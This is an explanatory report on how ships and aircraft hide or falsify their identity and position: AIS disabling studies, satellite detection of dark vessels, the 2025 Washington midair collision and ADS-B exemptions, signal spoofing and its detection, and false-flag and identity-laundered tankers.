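Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, looked for AIS disabling in fishing fleets worldwide, using 3.7 billion AIS messages from 2017 to 2019. They first set aside the gaps that were hardest to judge: those within 50 nautical miles of shore, those in areas where satellites picked up few messages, and those shorter than 12 hours. They counted a remaining gap as suspected disabling if satellites had been receiving the vessel's messages often just before it began. A vessel that vanished for at least 12 hours under these conditions had probably stopped transmitting.

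They found 55,368 such gaps, by vessels from 101 flag states. More than 40 per cent of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one, but the gaps hid only 3.2 per cent of the vessels' activity if long gaps are capped at two weeks, or 6.0 per cent (over 4.9 million hours) if they are counted in full.

The team tested its rule on labelled gaps from another satellite company's data. Of the gaps the rule flagged, 86 per cent were deliberate. Of the gaps that were not deliberate, it wrongly flagged 3.72 per cent. Welch and colleagues had chosen the rule by its F0.5 score, which penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. The score combines precision P, the share of flagged gaps that were deliberate, with recall R, the share of deliberate gaps that the rule flagged:

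F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

In the test, 86% of the gaps that the rule flagged as deliberate really were. Its F0.5 score of 0.739 implies that it caught only about 47% of the deliberate gaps, so the true number of deliberate gaps could well be higher than the study's count.

A flag is also less likely to be right when few gaps are deliberate, as in a mostly honest fleet. Suppose a coast guard has 1,000 gaps to examine and 300 are deliberate. The rule would flag about 141 of those 300 and 26 of the other 700, so about 84 per cent of its flags would be right. If only 100 were deliberate, it would flag about 47 of them and 33 of the other 900, and fewer than 60 per cent of its flags would be right.

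The rule also can't distinguish a set that somebody switched off from one that broke down in an area of good reception, and it doesn't show motive.

### Why crews switch off

To look for motives, Welch and colleagues compared where vessels went silent with where vessels fished and kept broadcasting. They used a machine-learning method that ranks possible explanations by how much each contributes to the prediction, as a percentage of the total. The last column of the table gives the reason each result suggests.

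| Type of fishing | Activity hidden | Most important factor | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna purse seining (a net drawn around a school) | 10.7–20.6% | Distance to pirate attacks (22%) | Safety |
| Squid jigging (hooks jerked up and down) | 5.0–7.2% | Refrigerated cargo ships waiting nearby (37%) | Handing over catch unobserved |
| Trawling | 3.5–5.0% | Chlorophyll, a sign of rich fishing grounds (50%) | Hiding good grounds from competitors |
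| Drifting longlines (lines of baited hooks) | 2.0–4.6% | Distance to shore (33%) | Crossing into another country's waters |

The tuna fleet hid the largest share of its activity and may have had one of the better reasons for doing so. But these findings are correlations between places, and nobody asked the crews why they switched off their signals. A trawler's captain might be hiding a good fishing ground from rivals, or illegal fishing there from inspectors.

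The evidence for concealment is strongest near maritime boundaries. A coastal country controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone, which usually extends 200 nautical miles from shore. Gaps in longliners' signals peaked at or just beyond that distance, and more than 96 per cent of all gaps next to such a zone were next to a foreign one. Part of the pattern arises because many of the world's best fishing grounds are just outside these zones. But the waters next to the zones of Argentina, Russia and Peru had a larger share of the gaps than of the fishing. The fishing vessel Oyang 77 stopped transmitting nine times beside Argentina's zone before the Argentine coast guard caught it, and it then faced charges of fishing illegally inside the zone.

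Another case shows that a gap in a vessel's AIS signal does not prove an illegal transfer, even when a transfer took place during the gap. A fishing vessel's AIS went silent, but a separate AIS device on its fishing gear kept broadcasting. The device's track showed the vessel meeting a refrigerated cargo ship, and the vessel's flag state confirmed that the two had transferred catch. Both ships had permission to do so.

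A vessel's own government can sometimes still track it after it disappears from public view. US trawlers caused a cluster of signal gaps off Alaska, where Welch and colleagues think crews were mostly hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. US authorities could still follow them through a vessel monitoring system, a separate tracker that crews can't legally turn off and whose messages competitors can't receive. Off Argentina and West Africa, most of the vessels that stopped transmitting came from distant countries. Their governments may have been tracking them, but governments share little of this data, so the coastal authorities probably couldn't see it.

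### Finding silent ships from space

A study of signal gaps can include only vessels that had been broadcasting. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo et al., 2024) started instead from satellite images of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021.

The images came from two European Space Agency missions, Sentinel-1, which carries radar, and Sentinel-2, which takes optical pictures, according to Mongabay's *AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing* (2024). A radar satellite works much like an airport's primary radar, showing a ship's hull as a bright spot against the sea, day or night and through cloud. The team trained neural networks to find vessels in the images and compared the results with the positions ships had broadcast. Vessels with no matching broadcast were not publicly tracked. Other models then estimated which vessels were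 likely to be fishing, as Global Fishing Watch's *Mapping Human Activity at Sea From Space* describes.

Paolo and colleagues found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels and 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessel activity were missing from public tracking systems.

Many countries don't require fishing vessels to carry AIS, so the figure of three-quarters includes vessels that never had a signal to switch off. It is much higher than the 3.2 to 6.0 per cent that Welch and colleagues found because their figure covers only vessels with AIS, far from shore, and measures a share of time rather than a share of vessels. The figure for transport and energy vessels isn't specific to tankers and ends in 2021, before the sanctions on Russian oil that followed the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it can't show how often the shadow fleet goes dark today.

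The study is stronger evidence that public tracking gives a distorted picture of where ships are. In the images, 7 of every 10 fishing vessels were in Asia and only 1 was in Europe, according to Global Fishing Watch, whereas AIS broadcasts suggest that the two regions have similar amounts of fishing. An analyst who assumes that areas without AIS broadcasts have no ships will be badly wrong about parts of Asia.

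An image can show where a ship was at a particular moment, its approximate length and often its probable type, but not its name, IMO number, flag or owner. Two ships side by side may be transferring cargo, but the image doesn't show what the cargo is or whether they have permission.

Investigators need another source to identify the ship. They might look for a tanker of the right length that stopped broadcasting nearby beforehand and reappeared afterwards. Such a match is plausible but uncertain, since another tanker of similar size may have been in the area. A patrol boat or aircraft can confirm the ship's identity by getting close enough to read the IMO number on the hull, but a government has to decide that the ship is worth the trip. Satellite detection is therefore most useful for showing a coast guard where to look.

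### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B, which became one of the most contested facts about the accident.

US regulations require ADS-B near major airports but exempt military aircraft on sensitive government missions. The helicopter was on a training flight for one pilot's annual evaluation, but Army procedures treated the flight as sensitive because of its route and landing sites, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The helicopter was therefore not required to broadcast.

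The helicopter did not broadcast ADS-B because its transponder was wrongly configured, not because of the exemption. About eight minutes before the collision, as the helicopter approached the busy airspace around the airport, the crew changed the transponder's mode, despite an Army rule that crews should not do so in flight. The NTSB thinks they were probably trying to turn ADS-B on, but the transponder still did not broadcast it. The helicopter had not transmitted ADS-B since the Army fitted the transponder in 2023, and a required check after installation should have caught the fault.

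Eight of the battalion's 25 helicopters, including this one, had no recent record of broadcasting. The other seven had stopped at various times between May and December 2023. The Army did not know about this, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (McKenny, 2026), a presentation by the head of the investigation's helicopter group. The Army had no routine for checking that the transponders still worked. The exemption probably made the problem harder to notice, since nobody expects a broadcast from a helicopter on a sensitive flight.

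The accident helicopter's transponder was also sending the wrong 24-bit address because of a faulty solder joint. The error had no effect on the accident, but it shows that even a false identity can have an innocent cause.

The NTSB concluded that the missing ADS-B broadcast did not contribute to the collision. The helicopter's transponder was still replying to radar, so the controller could see its position and speed. Ground receivers could also calculate its position by comparing when its signals reached each of them, and part of its track appeared in public flight databases. The airliner could not have used the broadcast anyway, because it had no ADS-B In, the equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts. The airliner's older collision-warning system, which sends signals to nearby transponders and receives their replies, detected the helicopter and alerted the crew about 19 seconds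 before impact.

The NTSB instead found that the probable cause was mainly the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, the FAA's failure to act on warnings, and a heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It also faulted the helicopter crew's visual separation, the performance of an overloaded control tower, and the Army for not making its pilots aware of altimeter errors.

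Equipment to receive position signals might have made more difference than a broadcast from the helicopter. In an NTSB simulation, a display using ADS-B In would have first alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the warning they got. Ground stations can relay radar positions to these displays, so the crew could have seen the helicopter even when it wasn't broadcasting. The NTSB still wants military aircraft to broadcast more, because the displays work best when every aircraft transmits.

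### Narrowing the military exemption

Congress had not yet changed the law on 7 December 2026, when leading members announced a deal between four committees, two from each chamber. The Senate had unanimously passed its bill, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025, and the House of Representatives had passed a rival bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. The two chambers then negotiated for months, particularly over military aircraft, according to *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026). Both chambers were expected to consider the agreed text as part of a larger year-end package, which would then need the president's signature.

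The deal would keep an exception for special mission aircraft but end it for routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials. The FAA would have a year to rewrite its rules and would have to review the exceptions annually. Auditors would compare how often agencies used the exception before and after the change, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The statement comes from the committee's Democrats, who accuse the military of having "exploited" the exception. Aircraft that must transmit ADS-B would also have to carry ADS-B In by the end of 2031.

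A flight like the helicopter's, made to test a pilot's proficiency, would apparently no longer qualify for the exemption. But its transponder would still have stayed silent until somebody corrected the settings. The NTSB has therefore recommended that the armed services check at least once a year that each aircraft's transponder is broadcasting and sending the right address. If fewer military flights could lawfully be silent, controllers and auditors would have more reason to investigate a missing broadcast, and regular checks would make a fault a less likely explanation.

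## False signals

When a ship stops broadcasting, an analyst can see the gap in its track. A false signal is harder to notice because the track looks complete. People spoof a name or a position for very different reasons.

### Three kinds of false signal

Some operators misstate the identity or position of their own ship. In April 2023 the New Konk, an oil tanker linked to North Korea, went silent in the East China Sea. Ten days later its AIS signal placed it off southern China, but *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) reports that the ship was spotted by satellite and had never left its original location. In such a case the operator is probably responsible, and a government can respond by inspecting the ship or penalising its owner.

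An outsider may instead broadcast signals for an invented ship or aircraft, or use the name of a real one. Then there is no crew to question, and the owner of any real ship or aircraft named is a victim. Authorities have to find the transmitter or give receivers a way to reject its messages.

Interference with satellite navigation can also make an honest crew broadcast a false position. Ships and aircraft mostly get their positions from navigation satellites, such as those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS). Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, so the receiver on board can't calculate its position. Someone can also imitate the signals, so that the receiver calculates a wrong position, which the ship or aircraft then broadcasts. The person causing the interference may not know they are doing it. In 2012 a truck driver passing Newark Airport accidentally interfered with the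 airport's GPS equipment, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*. Punishing the crew would be pointless. Governments have to stop the interference, and crews need another way to navigate.

These cases are easy to confuse because "spoofing" can refer to either one. Shipping analysts usually use the word for a false AIS message, while aviation officials often use it for a false satellite signal. A headline about a "spoofed" tanker may therefore mean that the crew lied or that somebody deceived the crew.

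### What security researchers found

Between 2012 and 2014, researchers showed that outsiders could create false signals in both AIS and ADS-B. In *Ghost in the Air(Traffic)*, Costin and Francillon (2012) injected false messages into ADS-B, among other attacks, and concluded that the attacks were "both easy and practically feasible" for a moderately sophisticated attacker.

Air traffic specialists disagreed about how difficult such attacks would be and how much harm they could do. A year later, Schäfer, Lenders and Martinovic addressed the dispute with controlled experiments in *Experimental Analysis of Attacks on Next Generation Air Traffic Communication*. They concluded that attacks could be cheap and effective, and that nobody should base a safety-critical air traffic decision on ADS-B alone. Controllers who also have radar already meet that condition, so the warning matters more in countries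 that have installed ADS-B instead of radar.

Research on AIS caused a similar argument. In 2013 Marco Balduzzi and other researchers at the security company Trend Micro showed that outsiders could add fake ships to public tracking websites and change the details of real ones. Balduzzi called AIS "fundamentally broken". Maritime analysts replied that the researchers had exaggerated the danger, according to Professional Mariner's *Web-based AIS fails hack security test, but navigation not threatened*. Officers don't steer by these websites, and a fake ship on one won't necessarily appear on the displays on any ship's bridge.

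*A Security Evaluation of AIS, Automated Identification System* (2014), the fuller study by Balduzzi and his colleagues, found weaknesses in the AIS protocol as well as in the websites, so that reply doesn't refute it. The study concluded that the weaknesses affected the transponders on ships everywhere, and more than 300,000 vessels carried AIS by then. The critics were probably right that collisions were not the main danger, because officers on the bridge don't rely on AIS alone. People ashore often do rely on it alone, and they are easier to deceive.

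The aviation dispute arose partly because aviation and security professionals did not understand each other. In *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security*, Strohmeier, Schäfer and colleagues (2016) examined more than a dozen wireless technologies used in air traffic communication and judged all of them insecure in concept, because "security was never part of their design". They also thought authorities were less willing to believe security researchers because the researchers lacked knowledge of aviation.

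### The tanker Khat Shekan

FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that a nonexistent tanker called Khat Shekan appeared on MarineTraffic and other public tracking sites around 21 November 2026. Its AIS signal showed an Iranian-flagged very large crude carrier that had passed through the Strait of Hormuz and crossed the line of the US naval blockade. TankerTrackers, a company that follows oil shipments, declared the signal false within hours, and satellite images showed no vessel making the reported movements.

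The size of the supposed ship probably helped, because a very large crude carrier is typically more than 300 metres long and hard to miss in a satellite image. There are fewer than a thousand in the world, so a specialist can know them individually.

The false track doesn't show who made it or why. An invented tanker can't deliver oil, and its name is Persian for "Line Breaker", so the aim may have been to make the blockade look ineffective. The United States had widened the blockade on 18 November to cover transfers of Iranian cargo between ships, and a day after the tanker appeared, President Trump said that any Iranian ship trying to breach the blockade would end up "at the bottom of the sea". That threat made the false track dangerous to real ships nearby, because somebody could mistake one of them for the invented tanker.

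### Phantom traffic near Washington

On 1 March 2025, about a month after the collision near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, several airliners approaching the same airport received collision warnings indicating other aircraft close by. Some crews broke off their landings, but the FAA said that there had been no other aircraft in the area.

The warnings came from the same type of collision-warning system that had alerted the airliner's crew in January, not from ADS-B. Several crews received them, which suggested a source outside the aircraft. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the US Navy had caused the warnings by testing counter-drone equipment nearby, although the FAA had warned them about interference. The false warnings therefore seem to have been unintentional. The harm is similar to that of deliberate false signals, since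 a crew that has seen several false warnings may hesitate over a real one.

### How common interference is

Aircraft lose GPS about twice as often as they did in 2021. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, puts the rate at 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures count lost signals, so they are of little use for estimating how often aircraft report a false position.

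The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted about 6,000 incidents of false satellite signals in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to an airport. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which takes the figure from Aviation Week, also quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times the reported one. Although the foundation campaigns for backups to GPS, the estimate it quotes is not far from official data. At a workshop in September, ICAO (2026) presented figures in which pilots reported only 2.6 to 8.1 per cent of detected interference events, depending on the month. If the same range applied to EASA's 6,000 incidents, the true total would be between about 74,000 and 230,000. This estimate is very rough because the two sets of figures cover different events and periods.

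Most of the places that GAO identifies as hotspots are near conflicts, including the Baltic region, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Radionavigation Lab's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) summarises a report in which Switzerland, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states told ICAO that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. Interference also occurs farther from wars. On 9 November 2026, a GPS disruption affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). The suspected cause was jamming, which would leave aircraft without a position rather than give them a wrong one.

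In the United States, interference around Dallas in 2022 delayed more than 230 departures, and pilots had to rely on radar guidance and ground navigation beacons. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) criticises the FAA for having no defined way to detect all such threats in real time, which FAA officials blamed on their budget. Without one, the agency can investigate only what somebody reports, and if American pilots report as rarely as ICAO's figures suggest, it never hears about most events.

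Jamming around the Strait of Hormuz disrupts the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026). The number of ships passing through the strait has also become uncertain. In late September, commercial tracking data showed fewer than ten passages a day in either direction, while US naval data showed about 30 in all, according to the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which advises merchant ships in the region. Interference could explain part of the difference, and so could crews switching off AIS for fear of attack.

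### Comparing arrival times

Anyone who doubts a broadcast can check it against something the sender doesn't control. Multilateration, for example, calculates a transmitter's position from the times at which its signal reaches several receivers.

Suppose two receivers, A and B, are 60 kilometres apart, and an aircraft reports that it is halfway between them. Its message should reach both receivers at the same moment. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the message reaches A 100 microseconds before B, the transmitter must be about 30 kilometres closer to A, and the reported position is false.

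Two receivers can disprove the claim but can't locate the transmitter, because many places are 30 kilometres closer to A than to B. A third receiver usually narrows the possibilities to one or two points on a map, and a fourth can supply the height. Multilateration can lead investigators to an outsider's transmitter and give controllers the true position of a legitimate aircraft affected by interference.

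Checking a ship's reported position by comparing when its message reaches different receivers requires several receivers within range, which rules out most of the ocean. The receivers' clocks must also agree very closely, since an error of one microsecond shifts the result by about 300 metres. Many receivers set their clocks by satellite navigation, so nearby interference can spoil the check as well as the broadcast. A ship that gives its true position under a false name will also pass the check.

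### Satellite images and impossible speeds

If a satellite image shows empty water at the position a large tanker is broadcasting, that is strong evidence that the broadcast is false, provided that the image and the broadcast come from the same moment. A ship at that position is much weaker evidence that the broadcast is true, because the image seldom shows which ship it is. Commercial trackers are buying more images to shorten the time between them. *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the data company Kpler has agreed to add daily pictures from Airbus. But a tanker doing 15 knots can travel nearly 670 kilometres between one day's picture and the next.

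Software can detect some false signals without extra equipment by looking for movements that no ship or aircraft could make. On 27 August 2026, the Russian-flagged tanker Pirop broadcast a position near the Bosporus and, at the same time, another about 800 kilometres away along the Turkish coast. At least one position was false, but the contradiction doesn't show which, if either, was true, or who sent the false signal. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) attributes such false positions to tankers hiding from Ukrainian drones as well as from sanctions enforcement.

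EASA applies a similar test to aircraft, treating a physically impossible speed between two reported positions as a possible sign of false satellite signals. It also calculates the share of aircraft in an area whose broadcasts indicate poor position quality, counting only those that sent good data earlier in the flight, which helps exclude faulty equipment. If dozens of aircraft lose accuracy in the same area on the same day, the cause is probably outside the aircraft.

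Public websites use the same broadcasts to map interference, but Barodzka (2026) cautions in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* that readers often misunderstand the maps. A red patch marks where aircraft had trouble, and the jammer may be far away. A clear patch may only mean that few aircraft flew there.

A plausibility check also misses any false track that its maker keeps plausible. The table compares what each check can do and also covers digital signatures, which neither AIS nor ADS-B has.

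| False signal | Arrival times | Satellite image | Speed check | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator misstates position | Detects it, with enough receivers | Often detects it | Catches only impossible tracks | Doesn't help, as the operator can sign a false position |
| Operator uses another ship's name | Doesn't help if the position is true | Helps if the ships look different | Helps if both ships are broadcasting | Helps if the operator lacks the other ship's key |
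| Outsider invents a vehicle | Detects it, with enough receivers | Often detects it | Catches only impossible tracks | Helps if receivers reject unsigned messages |
| Interference affects an honest vehicle | Can supply the true position | Can supply the true position, usually late | Often detects it | Doesn't help, as the equipment signs the wrong position |

### Why the broadcasts are still unsigned

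Signing would let a receiver reject an impostor immediately, even in mid-ocean with no second receiver in range. It would also help with attribution, because an operator who signed a false position would find it hard to blame an outsider unless somebody had stolen the key.

Installed equipment is a large obstacle, because hundreds of thousands of ships and aircraft carry equipment that can't sign messages or check signatures, and owners would have to replace or modify it. Until most of them did, an officer on the bridge could hardly ignore an unsigned message, because it might come from a real ship on a collision course. An outsider could therefore keep sending false unsigned messages, and the first owners to pay for new equipment would get little protection.

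An ADS-B message, at 112 bits, and a standard AIS position report, at 168, are also too short to hold a common compact digital signature, which has 512 bits.

A receiver in Rotterdam would also need to recognise keys from every flag state. A fraudulent registry could issue keys as easily as it issues certificates, and signatures made with them would be valid.

Safety broadcasts are meant for strangers, who could read a signed message but would find the signature harder to check. *TBRD*, a proposal for authenticating drones' Remote ID, aims to let observers verify a drone they have never encountered without loading its key in advance.

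TBRD saves space with a method called TESLA, which replaces the signature with a short code. The drone computes the code from the message and a secret key, and publishes the key a little later. The receiver stores the message until the key arrives and then checks the code. By then a forger can't use the key, because receivers no longer accept it for new messages. The receiver needs a reasonably accurate clock and a trusted record that links the drone to its series of keys. A service supplier would maintain that record. The short delay could matter to a pilot avoiding a collision, though it hardly matters to a police officer looking for a drone's pilot.

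Similar proposals exist for ADS-B. *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) reviews one that uses shortened signatures and another called CABBA, short for "compatible authenticated bandwidth-efficient broadcast". Despite its name, CABBA would require changes to the ADS-B protocol and, according to the review, significant changes to existing aircraft and air traffic systems. The review also expresses doubt that encryption and authentication alone could deal with false data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) treats authentication and location checks as separate groups of defences. Location checks have a practical advantage, because an air traffic authority can install more receivers without modifying any aircraft.

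The VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), the planned successor to AIS, may give ships more room for signatures. It keeps the AIS channels and adds others that carry much more data, including by satellite. IMO has been preparing rules that would let ships carry VDES equipment in place of an AIS set. In 2022 Gareth Wimpenny and colleagues at the lighthouse authorities of Britain and Ireland proposed a way of signing AIS messages that would still work with older sets. The extra capacity removes the space problem, but signatures still need keys that every country trusts, and a ship with VDES can still send ordinary, unsigned AIS messages.

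## False and borrowed registrations

A tanker can broadcast its true position under the name and flag on its certificate of registry, and the certificate can still be worthless because no government issued it. A digital signature on the broadcast would not reveal this. An inspector has to check with the country named on the certificate or examine the ship closely.

### Four kinds of misleading registration

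A ship sails under a false flag if it claims to be registered in a country that has no valid entry for it. The IMO also counts ships as falsely flagged if they keep flying a country's flag after their registration there has ended.

A fraudulent register is a website or company that sells entries without the authority of the country it names. Any ship that relies on such an entry has a false flag, even if its owner paid for the certificate in good faith.

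A ship with a borrowed identity uses the name and IMO number of another vessel, sometimes one that has been sent for scrap. The register entry may be genuine, but it belongs to a different ship.

An entry can also be valid and still conceal the owner behind a company, often lawfully.

| | Valid entry for this ship? | Ship's own IMO number? | Where the truth is usually found |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flag | No | Usually | The flag state's own records |
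| Entry from a fraudulent register | No | Usually | The government the register claims to represent |
| Borrowed identity | No, the entry is for another ship | No | The ship itself, or images of it |
| Concealed owner | Yes | Yes | Company records, often in another country |

### How many ships fly false flags

The IMO's database listed 587 ships with false flags in November 2026, up from 529 in April, according to Schuler's *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (2026). Nearly 40 countries have reported misuse of their flags.

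The count depends on governments noticing and reporting the misuse, so part of the rise may come from better reporting. IMO also changes a ship's status when it joins a genuine register, so the figure of 587 leaves out ships that had already moved from a false registration to a real one.

The data company Kpler also found a rise, from 157 ships at risk of using false flags in November 2025 to 354 in October 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026). About 90 per cent of such ships were tankers carrying oil, chemicals or gas.

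False flags have instead become less common in Russia's shadow fleet. FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026) reports that the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, counted 101 of the fleet's ships under false flags in October 2025 and 45 at the end of June 2026. Many owners have moved their ships to Russia's own register, which 107 vessels joined between January 2025 and June 2026, according to CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026). CREA credits European detentions for the change. A tanker that moves to the Russian register has a true flag, but it can still carry the same oil for the same hidden owner.

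False flags are also a safety problem. Of the 529 ships on IMO's earlier list, 356 had no classification society to inspect their hull and machinery, according to Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting*. The US Treasury also warns that falsely flagged ships have no valid insurance for damage to others, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions India-Based Couple Accused of Running Global Maritime Fraud Network* (2026). A coastal country might therefore be unable to recover the cost of an oil spill.

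Some false claims of registration are easy to disprove. Tonga closed its international register in 2002, but Shipping Tribune reports that 13 tankers were using its flag. IMO's list includes 32 ships that falsely claimed the flag of Curaçao, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia. Infomarine notes that Curaçao's real fleet has fewer than 20 ships and no tankers, so a port official can tell that a tanker's Curaçao certificate is false with little or no examination.

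### Registers with no country behind them

A fraudulent register is harder to recognise when the country does register foreign ships, because governments often hire private companies to run their registers. LISCR, a company in Virginia, runs Liberia's register, one of the world's largest. The test of a register is whether the government has authorised its operator and whether that authority is still in force, since a private operator with a foreign address is not a sign of fraud.

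In November 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Suniel Kumar Sharma and Jaspreet Preeti Shahid, a couple based in India, and on companies linked to them. It accuses them all of selling false flags to tankers carrying Iranian oil. These sanctions are an administrative measure, not a criminal conviction.

OFAC's *Iranian Shadow Fleet Reliance on False Flags for Sanctions Evasion* (2026), an alert from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, says that the network originally provided legitimate services for Dominica, Guyana, Eswatini and Nicaragua. Those countries withdrew its authority after signs of corruption and after it gave flags to shadow fleet ships, but in several cases it continued to issue flags long afterwards. The Treasury's announcement gives a less favorable account of the network's history, according to Newsroom America's summary, which says that the couple sought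 to impersonate Dominica's registrar as early as 2014.

Guyana's experience supports the claim that the network kept operating without authority. Splash247 reported that after Guyana ended its contract with one of the companies involved, IMO warned in a circular that the company's register was still issuing certificates. A former contractor is probably harder to detect than a complete impostor, because a port may have accepted its certificates for years and new ones may look the same.

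Closing a fraudulent register may stop its customers' ships only briefly, since they can move to another. Lloyd's List followed a tanker, formerly called Freya, that moved from a fraudulent Guyana register to a fraudulent Malawi one. It then moved to a supposed Angolan register whose website was still under construction, its second change of flag in two weeks. The analysis company Windward identified 20 fraudulent registers in early 2026, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*.

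### The tanker Sun

European Union forces boarded the oil tanker Sun in the Mediterranean on 30 August 2026. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said they suspected it of sailing under a false flag (Schuler, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026).

The ship was built in 2005 and its managers are in Turkey. In 2026 it claimed to be registered in Cameroon, but the public ship database Equasis listed it as having used false flags of Timor-Leste and Benin in 2025, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Stops Sixth Shadow Fleet Tanker Suspected of False Flag* (2026). Cameroon has a real register, but officials are suspicious of ships that claim its flag because of the amount of fraud. Cameroon suspended registrations during 2026 under pressure from European and other governments.

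Two false flags in a row are a good reason to check the third, but they don't prove that it is false, since an owner who can't get another fraudulent flag may apply for a genuine one. Only Cameroon's records could show whether the third flag was genuine. A signed AIS message would only have confirmed that the ship was the Sun, which nobody doubted.

Databases can link a ship's successive flags because its IMO number stays the same. The link breaks if the ship also acquires a new IMO number.

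### Ships with a new IMO number

*Unmasked* (Boling, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) describes cases of what it calls identity laundering, in which somebody obtained an IMO number under false pretences for a ship that did not exist, and a real ship then used it. C4ADS, a non-profit organisation in Washington that investigates illicit networks, found at least 11 ships involved in these cases, many of them linked to fuel smuggling for North Korea.

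The UN Security Council sanctioned the tanker Kingsway in December 2017 for transferring fuel to a North Korean ship, which barred it from ports worldwide. Taiwan turned it away from Kaohsiung the following month. In January 2021 the Kingsway anchored off Kaohsiung for a month under the name Shun Fa and a different IMO number, which was in IMO's records. South Korean authorities detained it at Busan in May 2021, after the false identity had lasted nearly three years.

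Investigators reconstructed the history by comparing IMO's records, AIS tracks and pictures of the ship. Satellite images showed the Kingsway at anchor off Singapore in 2018 while workers repainted its grey deck green. The Kingsway and another tanker under a false identity later broadcast the same IMO number for two days, which should never happen when ships use their own numbers. The other tanker's false entry was the first to fail, when its status in IMO's database changed to "never existed" in May 2020.

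The Subblic is a more complicated case because it used the identity of a real ship. A Japanese surveillance aircraft photographed it beside a North Korean tanker in February 2018, and the Subblic never again broadcast under its own IMO number. In May 2019, satellite images showed it at the position where the Hai Zhou 168, a tanker with a clean record, was broadcasting.

Boling and colleagues then looked for the real Hai Zhou 168. It was a Thai tanker built in 1986, previously called the Smooth Sea 28, and it had spent 20 months in Bangkok having its deck rebuilt. It sailed to a Chinese shipyard in September 2018. According to shipping records, the yard launched a new tanker of similar size, the Smooth Sea 22, four days after it arrived. When the old tanker left in January 2019, its AIS signal stopped, and the Smooth Sea 22 made its first broadcast three minutes later, about 300 metres away.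 The investigators concluded that the two tankers were the same ship. It had probably been given a new identity as the Smooth Sea 22, which left its old identity free for the Subblic to use.

Some of this is inference, because C4ADS did not see the applications for the IMO numbers and could not say which documents were forged or who had checked them. The images and tracks are much stronger evidence that the ships changed identity than of who arranged it. Lloyd's List reported in *IMO 'defrauded' by North Korea vessel identity laundering scheme* that IMO said it was reviewing the claims.

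If AIS messages had carried signatures, the Kingsway's would have been valid, because an authority that issued keys based on IMO's records would have given one to the Shun Fa. Signatures might have hindered the Subblic, which needed the identity of an existing ship, the Hai Zhou 168. But the company that managed the Subblic had also become the registered owner of the Hai Zhou 168, so it would probably have held that ship's key.

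These eleven ships, few compared with the 587 on IMO's list, are only the cases that investigators solved, and each took more time, skill and satellite imagery than most port authorities have. A mistake at registration also has serious consequences, because other organisations rely on the result. The cargo ship Talent Ace, which South Korea detained in January 2018, had used a fraudulently obtained IMO number for only a month. In that time it reportedly joined Togo's register and obtained the services of a classification society, and it may have obtained insurance from a German provider.

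### Aircraft with unverified owners

The US aircraft register covers about 300,000 civil aircraft, and for most of its history the FAA has largely accepted applicants' statements of who they are without checking them. GAO's *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020) found that the agency generally relied on applicants to certify their own eligibility and did not verify their identity, address or ownership of the aircraft.

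To register an aircraft with the FAA, an owner generally has to be a US citizen or permanent resident, or a company that meets similar conditions. In 2018, 41 per cent of registrations belonged to corporations and limited liability companies. Checking a director's driving licence wouldn't reveal who controls such a company. GAO therefore recommended that the FAA also record every person or entity owning more than 25 per cent of an aircraft through a company that isn't publicly traded.

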